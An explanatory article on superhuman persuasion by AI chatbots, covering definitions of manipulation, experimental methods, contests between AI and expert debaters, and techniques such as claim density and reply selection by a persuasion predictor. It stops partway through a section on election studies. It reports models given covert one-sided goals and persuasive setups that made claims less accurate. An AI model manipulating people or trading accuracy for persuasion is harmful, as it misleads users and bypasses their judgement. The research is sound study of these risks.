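# Superhuman persuasion by AI systems: the risk and how to explain it to non-experts

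## What is superhuman persuasion?

Superhuman persuasion is the ability of an AI system to change people's beliefs or behavior more effectively than the most persuasive humans can. Researchers in AI safety and political communication use the term, usually when discussing chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text. Much of the disagreement over whether such a system already exists comes from people using the term in both a narrow and a broad sense.

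The research centres on short text conversations, about ten minutes long, that leave a person less sure of something after typing to a stranger or a machine. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time. One participant doubted that aircraft could have brought down the twin towers, because jet fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel. The chatbot replied that the fuel reaches 1,832 degrees Fahrenheit, at which steel gives way without melting, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024), in *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their...*. Another participant thought Lee Harvey Oswald was too poor a shot to have killed President Kennedy, and learned that Oswald had been a sharpshooter in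 the Marines and fired from about 90 yards. The chats ran to three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average, and participants knew they were talking to an AI. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory finished below the midpoint of the belief scale, though most participants still believed their theory. Two months later, average belief had not risen again.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

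Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, without force or payment, so threats and bribes don't count. Manipulation is persuasion that deceives people or exploits weaknesses in how they reason. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, but manipulation doesn't require it. A man who plays on his sister's guilt to borrow money manipulates her even if everything he tells her is true.

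This vocabulary follows *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper largely from Google DeepMind that divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to impair a person's decision-making.

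Both definitions depend on a text's likely effect on its reader, and neither requires the AI system to intend anything. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, had also left out intent, because a system can change beliefs that nobody meant it to change. They cite Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 was checking the company's LaMDA chatbot for discriminatory language and came to believe that it was sentient, though Google had no wish to convince him of that.

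Many ethicists regard manipulation as wrong in itself, because it bypasses a person's judgement instead of appealing to it. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, call this "process harm". They distinguish it from "outcome harm", which occurs when the person believes or does something against their own interests as a result. A chatbot that tries and fails to frighten someone into a bad investment causes process harm but no outcome harm. Rational persuasion can also lead to harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who is persuaded by good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

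El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the division between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Selecting true facts to mislead someone blurs the line further. Suppose a chatbot meant to talk a patient out of a medicine lists five real side effects but omits that each one affects only one patient in ten thousand. Every sentence is true, but the patient gets a false picture of the risk. The chatbot has supplied relevant facts, as in rational persuasion, and misrepresented the information as a whole, as in manipulation. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, avoids this choice by counting both selectively true but misleading claims and outright lies as persuasion. Researchers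 still disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The experiments have the same difficulty. Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a covert goal and told it to argue one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. In one version they also told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone, but it still had only one side to argue. The conspiracy chats were one-sided as well, since Costello and colleagues instructed the model to talk people out of their belief, though there the facts mostly supported the model's side. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of its claims and judged one misleading and the rest true. When participants brought up a conspiracy that had really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra experiments on unwitting subjects, the chatbot could not talk them out of it. "It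 wasn't like mind control," Rand told the Los Angeles Times. This is fair evidence of rational persuasion, but it comes from comparing the chatbot's claims with the facts, and the size of the change in belief could not have provided it.

### Narrow and broad senses of "superhuman"

In the narrow sense, an AI system is superhuman at persuasion if it beats the best humans tested at one defined task, such as changing a stranger's view in a short text chat. The comparison is limited to people experimenters can recruit, who may include champion debaters but are unlikely to include a serving head of government. In the broad sense, the system would have to clearly exceed the most persuasive humans across many kinds of influence, including long relationships, politics and mass movements. Linch's examples of this broader influence include changing what people think others will do, as when a plotter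 convinces each general that all the others already support a coup.

In an earlier Forethought essay, Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, set out four admittedly crude tiers of ability:

| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Median human | A person of ordinary persuasive ability |
| Median professional, at their own job | Salespeople making sales, marketers marketing, diplomats negotiating |
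| Peak human | Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion, Donald Trump on television and in tweets, the top comedians at comedy |
| Genuinely superhuman | Meaningfully better than the peak tier on several important dimensions |

No single person has every skill in the third tier. Kissinger, for example, was not a stand-up comedian. A system could also surpass the best humans at one kind of persuasion while remaining mediocre at another. The fourth tier requires an advantage on several dimensions, but not hypnosis or arguments that work on everybody. Linch's central examples are an AI substantially better than Clinton at politics or than Muhammad at leading a religious movement. Whether any system could exceed the best humans by that much is a separate dispute.

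Two people can therefore agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether AI is superhuman. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, uses the narrow sense and calls frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, superhuman "on paper". Tadepalli cites *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), in which the models competed against champion debaters and professional canvassers. Linch accepts the result of that contest but places current systems between the median human and the median professional, because that estimate covers persuasion of every kind and gives more weight to how little has visibly changed in the world. For laboratory settings alone, Linch puts them higher, between the expert and the peak human. Tadepalli also doubts that the laboratory results carry over to elections or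 social media, so the two writers disagree mainly about which sense of the word to use.

The phrase "superhuman persuasion" became widely known through a post on X by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. On 25 October 2023 he wrote that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this might lead to some very strange outcomes. Fox News covered the forecast about a week later in Lee (2023), *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. The post had 4.52 million views by the time Tadepalli reproduced it in November 2026. Burtell and Woodside had already warned in March 2023 that highly persuasive AI systems could contribute to a loss of human control over the future.

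Altman's post did not define the term, so whether his forecast has come true depends on which sense one uses. Superhuman persuasion already exists in the narrow sense, for text conversation, but not in the broad sense. The order Altman predicted also looks less certain than it did. Linch wrote in December 2026 that superhuman persuasion now seemed somewhat less likely to come before fully automated AI research. Altman's concern has meanwhile shifted towards cases like Lemoine's. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler recorded in October 2025, he explained why accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover.

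### How an experiment measures persuasion

Claims about the narrow sense rest on experiments, most of which share a design. Participants rate how far they agree with a statement, from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign each participant to a conversation with a persuader or to a control group that has a neutral conversation. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the two groups.

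Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the conversation, including traits nobody measured, such as stubbornness. The control group shows how much ratings would have moved anyway, since people who answer the same question twice often give slightly different numbers. In the conspiracy experiments, the control group chatted with the model about neutral topics, such as whether cats or dogs are better. Their belief in the conspiracy still fell by about 1% in the first experiment and 3% in the second. In the first, 2.4% of the control group also fell below the midpoint, so the chatbot's arguments don't account for all of the 27.4% who did so in the treatment group.

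The meaning of a persuasion result depends on what the control group did. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their control group a neutral chat, so their figures measure the persuader's full effect. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that already favoured one option, so their figures measure only what the conversation added to reading a one-sided case. The two sets of results are therefore not directly comparable.

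In an invented example, 200 residents of a town rate a plan to close its main street to cars, from 0 for total opposition to 100 for total support. Their average rating is 40. A computer randomly splits them into two groups of 100, each of which also averages 40. The control group chats about cooking, and its average rises to 42. The other group talks to a chatbot that argues for the plan, and its average rises to 52. The effect of the persuasion is 52 − 42 = 10 percentage points, because two of the 12 points the second group gained would have come without any persuasion.

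It is tempting to conclude that 10% of the residents switched from opposing the plan to supporting it, but the average does not contain that information. Leave the two-point drift aside and take three towns of 100 people, each with an average of 40 before the chat and 50 after it:

| Town | Ratings before | Effect of the chat | Average shift | Switched sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 people at 20, 50 at 60 | Everyone rises by 10 | 10 points | 0% |
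| B | 50 people at 20, 50 at 60 | 20 opponents rise by 50, nobody else moves | 10 points | 20% |
| C | 50 people at 35, 50 at 45 | Everyone rises by 10 | 10 points | 50% |

In Town A, opponents move from 20 to 30 and supporters from 60 to 70, so the result of a vote would not change. In Town C, half the residents cross the midpoint because they began close to it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes a case like Town A when he compares a 10-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talking to the barman, and leaving lukewarm about it but still preferring white wine.

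The number of people who switch sides has to be counted separately from the average change in belief. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the neutral chat did, and the share of people who crossed the midpoint was 25 percentage points higher. In the contest with expert humans, AI moved ratings by about 14 points on average, and 48% of the people who had started out opposed ended up in support, though that figure includes anyone who would have switched without persuasion.

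Percentages and percentage points are also easy to confuse. A rating that drops from 80 to 63 has lost 17 points, or about 21% of its starting value. The Los Angeles Times reported that agreement fell by an average of 21%. That figure is also relative to the starting rating, not a number of points on the scale or the share of participants who gave up their theory.

Not every study uses a scale from 0 to 100, so researchers often convert results into standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers spread. If the ratings in the invented town have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 10-point effect is 0.4 standard deviations. A 0.6-point shift on a seven-point scale is also 0.4 standard deviations if the ratings on that scale have a standard deviation of 1.5. The conversion makes results comparable across scales, but it also makes them depend on how much the participants differed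 from one another to begin with. Among participants who believed in fraud in the 2020 US election, the chatbot of Costello and colleagues lowered belief by 10.6 points, or 0.82 standard deviations. In a supplementary sample from another recruitment firm, it lowered belief by nearly the same amount, 11.0 points, but this was only 0.53 standard deviations.

Ratings like these measure an attitude effect, which is a change in what people say they think. A behaviour effect is a change in what they do, such as signing a petition or giving money. To measure a behaviour effect, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus at the end of the conversation and recorded how much of it each person donated to Save the Children. They kept the random assignment and the neutral control chat, and reported the result in percentage points of the bonus, so one point means one extra penny donated per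 person.

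## Do AI systems already persuade better than skilled people?

AI systems already persuade better than skilled people in short text conversations. In experiments that ran from October 2025 to May 2026, frontier models changed strangers' views on policy more than champion debaters and professional fundraisers did under the same conditions. Most earlier studies compared AI with ordinary people and found the two about equally persuasive.

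### Comparisons before 2026

IBM began building a debating system, Project Debater, in 2012 to face a champion in a live debate. It worked quite differently from today's chatbots. It searched some 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence, combined them with stock arguments that people had written or edited, and fitted the result into a template for a speech. In February 2019 it argued for subsidising preschools against Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 world universities championships. The audience voted before and after, but such a vote is a poor measure of skill, according to *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021). Before the debate, 79% of the audience already agreed with Project Debater's side, so it could win over at most 21%, while Natarajan could win over up to 87%.

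The IBM team instead asked crowd workers to rate opening speeches on 78 topics without telling them who or what had written each one. Project Debater scored well above other automatic systems and a little below human experts. Slonim called it "still somewhat inferior on average" to expert debaters in Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*. The crowd workers judged whether each speech was good, not whether it changed their minds.

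*Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) is a meta-analysis, a study that statistically combines the results of many others. Across 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants, AI was as persuasive as humans overall, but weaker at changing what people intended to do. The finding has little bearing on current chatbots. "AI" in these experiments included smart speakers, robot journalists, recommendation systems and AI doctors, according to a summary by CityU, the Hong Kong university where Huang works. The paper also came out less than a year after ChatGPT, too early for many of the experiments to have used a similar language model.

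In April 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested single written arguments in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. People and models each wrote about 250 words supporting claims such as "emotional AI companions should be regulated", and other participants rated their agreement with the claim before and after reading an argument. The human arguments scored highest, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The human writers competed for a bonus but had no special expertise in persuasion. The model's score, however, was an average over four different sets of instructions, so the less effective ones lowered it.

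*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion in live debates. Each of 900 participants debated either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent received personal data about the participant (age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation). Compared with a human opponent who had no such data, GPT-4 with the data raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2%, which doesn't mean that it convinced 81% more people. When one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 64.4% of the time. Without the data, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than people.

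The original paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal data than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that finding in *Author Correction* in September because of a calculation error. The corrected difference is not statistically significant, so the experiment can't establish that the data gave GPT-4 its edge. The researchers also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it produced less text than its human opponents. Later experiments suggest that this limit may have made it considerably less persuasive.

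Money might have made the human persuaders try harder. Liu, Salvi and colleagues tested this with a ten-question quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer the persuader was promoting, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the persuader and 59.9% when a person was.

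Those rates include answers that the quiz takers would have given anyway, so their scores are a better measure of the persuaders' effect. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. When persuaders argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62.4% with humans and 55.1% with Claude. When they argued for the right answer, it rose to 78.0% with humans and 82.4% with Claude.

Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly one point per question. Quiz takers seem to have become warier of it. After Claude argued for a wrong answer and they remained confident in the right one, they followed its later advice less often. This drop did not occur with human persuaders. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was better than people at misleading quiz takers but had no significant lead overall.

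*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the GPT-4 debates and the Claude quiz. The average difference between language models and people was 0.02 standard deviations, which would be half a point on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. The individual results varied far more than chance would explain. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In seven of the twelve, participants read a fixed message instead of having a conversation. The average is a fair summary of that research, but it doesn't measure how the newest models perform in conversation or how they compare with experts.

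### The contest with experts

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to give human persuaders the best possible chance in a study released in June 2026 and later revised to add a follow-up survey. The team is mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In four experiments with 18,978 conversations, 295 human persuaders and several AI models tried to influence 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered all four experiments, meaning that they put their plans on record before collecting the data, which makes it harder to run many analyses and report only the flattering ones.

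The first three experiments measured changes in agreement on ten UK policy issues. The text conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or a machine. The AI persuaders, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, were all told to rely on information, the approach that had worked best in earlier research.

Four groups of people competed against them:

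| Group | Who they were | Pay | Preparation | Effect above control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 online workers | £12 an hour, plus £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 top performers from a field of 1,154 | £24 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000, and about £8 per conversation | Four days' notice and about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
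| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | £30 an hour, the same prizes, and about £8.50 per conversation | Three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and five practice conversations | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm | £140 an hour and the same prizes | One week's notice | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

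The tournament winners had come through four elimination rounds over three weeks. The debaters, who included four world champions and eleven continental champions, chose the ten issues they expected to argue most persuasively. Both groups' pay per conversation depended on how well they did relative to AI.

The leads in the table come from an analysis that pools the three policy experiments. AI moved ratings by about 13 points more than a neutral chat did, and the debaters achieved roughly two-thirds of that effect. In the first two experiments alone, AI did slightly better, at 13.9 points. The statistical uncertainty is modest. The 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) for AI's lead over the debaters is 3.1 to 6.1 points.

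Averages like these could hide a few exceptional people, who are the ones that matter in the narrow sense of "superhuman". Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated each persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments. The best was a debater at 9.9 points, 4.0 points below AI. Because each person had only a limited number of conversations, the statistical method pulled extreme results towards the group average, which could understate an exceptional person's effect. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 individual estimates were significantly higher than AI's at the usual threshold. Chance alone would produce about 16 such results if everyone were exactly as persuasive as AI, so these three are not good evidence that any human could beat it.

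The contest tested only some kinds of expertise. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but in the contest they had to type. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. Linch's examples of peak human persuasion are statesmen and entertainers, most of whom became famous by speaking, and nobody in the contest resembled them.

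All the persuaders were also strangers to their audience, writing in an anonymous chat window. AI's lead over them doesn't show whether it could beat someone the audience already trusts, such as a family doctor or an old friend. The audience came from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research, so everyone had agreed in advance to a conversation and was earning about £12 an hour for it. AI's advantage held in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, divided by such things as demographics and politics. This suggests that the advantage doesn't depend much on differences among volunteers, but people who would never sign up may respond differently.

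### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The debaters might have become more persuasive by studying their opponent, just as people improve at board games by practising against superhuman programs. For the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues brought back 43 of the debaters and gave them a coaching tool for two four-hour sessions. The debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also review their own earlier conversations, see how far each had shifted the other person's view, and check what an AI would have written at any point. Until then, they had received no feedback on how persuasive they were.

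They then argued the same issues again. Their messages were 19% longer, and they made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily have been chance. The resulting effect, 9.7 points above the control group, was still the largest of any human group.

The gap between the debaters and AI narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1. The 6.0 is larger than the 4.6 in the table because it uses AI's performance in the first experiment alone, while the table pools AI's performance across three experiments. We compare the 4.1 with the 6.0 because both measure the gap within a single experiment. Longer practice might achieve more, since eight hours of coaching is not much for someone with years of training in another style of argument.

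The same experiment also tested the opposite approach, taking away the AI's advantage in writing speed, which coaching could not give a person. In the first experiment, the debaters wrote an average of 54 words per message in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The researchers made one version of the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and kept its messages to about 55 words on average.

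The slowed AI did no better than the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 points in the AI's favour. AI without the limit beat the slowed version by 4.2 points. Under human limits, AI was about as persuasive as a well-prepared champion debater, and it won only when it could produce text faster.

This makes the result less mysterious than the word "superhuman" suggests, but the advantage in text is still real, because chatbots in ordinary use don't have to wait a minute and a half or stop after 55 words. The advantage may not carry over to speech, since a listener can't skim and would struggle to follow a system that talked five times as fast as a person. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text, and voice, eye contact and rapport may also make people more or less persuasive, regardless of how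 fast they give information.

The test also leaves open whether length or speed matters more, since the researchers limited both together. Their chat platform also handicapped people by disabling copying and pasting, to keep out AI-written text, and by preventing human persuaders from typing until their partner had replied. A campaigner at work could paste in paragraphs from a prepared file, which would make up some of the lost output.

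### How many claims, and how many of them true

Longer messages leave room for more facts. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to identify every checkable claim in the conversations and compare it with information on the web. Unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of humans and AI models, those that made more claims on average tended to change people's minds more, and the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

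Participants' impressions fit this explanation. When the researchers slowed the AI, participants rated both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower out of 100. Their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well they felt understood fell by about half as much. The slowed AI also seemed more human to them.

Still, a pattern across 13 averages is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the number of claims. The coached debaters' rise of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that they made between four and five per conversation. That is less than half as many as the slowed AI made, yet they were just as persuasive, so something other than the number of claims must have helped them. The researchers conclude only that claim density explains much of AI's lead, and they can't say why it works. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list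 might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its contents.

Liu and colleagues had earlier linked Claude's success in the quiz to confident language, especially absolute words such as "completely" and "totally". These words can't explain AI's lead in the contest with experts, because AI used fewer of them than people did.

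The accuracy of the claims seems to have mattered little. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and just as strongly with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Participants also rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", but these ratings were almost unrelated to the share of false claims they had received. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

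Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A person talking to one of the less accurate models may not notice its errors. The quiz takers who grew suspicious of Claude had an advantage because they already felt sure of the right answer when it argued for the wrong one, but few people know enough about ten areas of government policy to catch a wrong statistic among 37 claims.

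### Persuading people to give money

In the fourth experiment, the donation test, participants could give part of their £1 bonus to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues again chose people with relevant experience to compete against AI, this time 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for the same prizes as before. The only AI model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve.

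People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more per pound than those who had a neutral chat, and people who talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more. The difference between AI and the canvassers was 14.7 pence per pound. AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave donated more. Participants also rated AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, although people who have just been convinced may rate everything about a conversation more highly.

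On the central estimates, AI was three times as effective as the canvassers. The true ratio could be much higher or lower, because the canvassers' own effect is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. AI's lead over them is more certain, at between 11.3 and 18.1 pence.

This is the strongest evidence so far that AI's advantage over skilled people extends beyond participants' stated opinions. However, the sums were very small, and the money came from a bonus participants had just received. Giving up part of an unexpected pound is very different from setting up a monthly payment from one's salary, and even more different from changing a vote or agreeing to a vaccination.

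### Effects after several months

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone they had tried to persuade to answer the questions again. From the policy experiments, 2,782 people did so, between five and ten months after their conversations. Most of the effect had gone:

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
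| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

Among the participants who returned, AI's remaining effect of 1.9 points was small but statistically distinguishable from zero, while the human persuaders' remaining 0.4 points was not. AI's lead was 1.5 points, down from 5.6 at the start. The researchers had not preregistered this survey, so it deserves somewhat less confidence than the main results.

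Some of the effect lasted, which eases an old worry that participants in such experiments may simply tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. Someone who was only being polite in the autumn has little reason to still give a slightly different answer the following September. The effect declined much more steeply than in the conspiracy experiments of Costello and colleagues, where average belief had not recovered after two months. The two results are hard to compare, because the topics differ and the policy participants had several more months to forget or hear other arguments.

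The effect on donations was no longer detectable about four and a half months after the fourth experiment. Returning participants received another £1 and decided again how much to give to Save the Children. Neither those who had talked to AI nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group. The researchers did not test whether another conversation in the meantime would have sustained the effect.

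## What makes an AI system persuasive?

How well an AI system changes people's opinions in conversation seems to depend most on how many facts and apparent facts it supplies. Instructions and extra training that raise this number increase persuasion more than personal data about the listener does, and they can increase it more than using a much larger model would. Getting people to act seems to work differently, and researchers don't yet know why.

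Most of the evidence on opinions comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In three experiments, UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, which argued for a position the researchers had chosen. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The paper reports 76,977 participants, while Simon puts the number of people at more than 42,000, which would make sense if many took part more than once.

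The study estimated how much each of several changes added to the persuasive effect, which averaged 9.4 points:

| Change | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of one seven months older | 3.5 points |
| Picking each reply with a second model that predicts persuasion | 2.3 points for open models, 0.6 for leading commercial ones |
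| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Giving the model personal information about the listener | 0.4 points |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 points |

These gains overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total.

### Model size

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the amount of calculation used in its initial training, which grows with both the model and the amount of text it learns from. Their largest model used more than ten thousand times as much calculation as their smallest. To isolate the effect of size, they gave the open models, which anyone can download and modify, identical follow-up training on ordinary conversations. Among these models, each tenfold increase in calculation added 1.8 points.

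Larger commercial models were not reliably more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, although experts believe GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 are considerably larger. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved them by only 8.6 points. The two GPT-4o versions are probably the same size, so the difference must come from what OpenAI did after the initial training, and the company doesn't publish those methods.

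If the overall trend continued, a model with a hundred times the computing power of the largest ones tested would gain about 3.2 points, slightly less than GPT-4o gained between versions. This forecast extrapolates beyond the data, and all of these models are more than a year and a half old.

### How a model learns to persuade

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Developers then train it further to hold conversations and follow instructions, which is called post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues added two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion.

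One method was to train open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.3 points, which could have been chance.

The other method used a second model to choose the chatbot's replies. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations, along with each participant's change in opinion, and used them to train a version of GPT-4o to predict how persuasive an unfinished conversation would be. At every turn of a new conversation, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, the predictor scored them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. This made the chatbot's replies more persuasive without changing the chatbot itself.

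Suppose a man opposes a tax on flights because his daughter lives in Spain. One possible reply sympathises with him, another cites figures showing how few people take most flights, and a third suggests exempting one trip a year. If the predictor estimates final ratings of 44, 51 and 48, the man sees only the reply with the figures.

Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers warn that people with little money could build highly persuasive systems, since a model of that size can run on a laptop. But the researchers' own system could not run on a laptop, because its predictor was a version of GPT-4o. A manipulator would need access to a similar model, as well as thousands of conversations with measured results.

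Commercial models gained much less from the predictor, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar for choosing among them to help much. The predictor compared only replies written under the same instruction, so a version that could switch between tactics might do better.

### Instructions and dense information

The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions at random. The most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some well-known campaign techniques did worse than the plain instruction. These included moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences before arguing.

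When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with a persuasive effect about 0.3 points larger. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models. This fits the later contest with experts, in which AI lost its lead once Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length.

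The link is still only a correlation, and an instruction to use evidence may also change a reply's tone, structure and apparent authority.

### The cost in accuracy

Most of the claims were reasonably accurate. An automated checker, whose scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, scored 81% of them above 50 out of 100. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The newer version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate overall than the older one. Imitation training, however, made the open models more accurate without making them noticeably more persuasive.

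The researchers also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who were initially opposed. In conversations of this kind, models made about 22 claims, 30% of which were inaccurate.

False claims don't seem to be what makes these systems persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use invented information, it did not become more persuasive, but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models run out of reliable facts and start using poorer ones. David Rand, who worked on the study, gave the same explanation in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, saying that a chatbot that needs a million facts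 will eventually run out of good ones.

### Personal data and conversation

There is only weak evidence that AI is more persuasive when it tailors political messages to individuals. People have feared such tailoring since at least the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data in election campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models a participant's initial rating and the reasons for it, and also trained models on details such as age, gender and party. No method added more than one point. The corrected results of Salvi and colleagues also show no significant benefit from personal data. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one.

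Some earlier work was more favourable to tailoring. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, participants rated messages that matched their political ideology as more persuasive, although people can rate a message as persuasive without being persuaded by it. Participants also offered more money to politicians who used matching messages, but only about $2 more out of $100 for a typical difference in ideology.

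All of these studies measured what a profile adds. Even without a profile, a chatbot can already tailor its arguments to what the person has just said. None of the experiments included a chatbot that had talked with the same person for months.

The advantage of conversation over a single message was much larger, at 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Length may be part of the reason, since a nine-minute exchange has room for far more than 200 words. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages in their smaller study. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) compared conversation with a fact sheet in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Unlike a fact sheet, a chat can answer a reader's particular objections, and the chats reduced belief in conspiracy theories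 about the shooting by 0.38 standard deviations more than the fact sheet did.

### Voters in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots during real election campaigns, in a paper published in Nature on the same day as the Science study. They recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, and later 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. Each person rated the candidates and then chatted with a model that argued for one of them. The researchers told the models to be respectful, acknowledge the person's views and rely on facts, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025).

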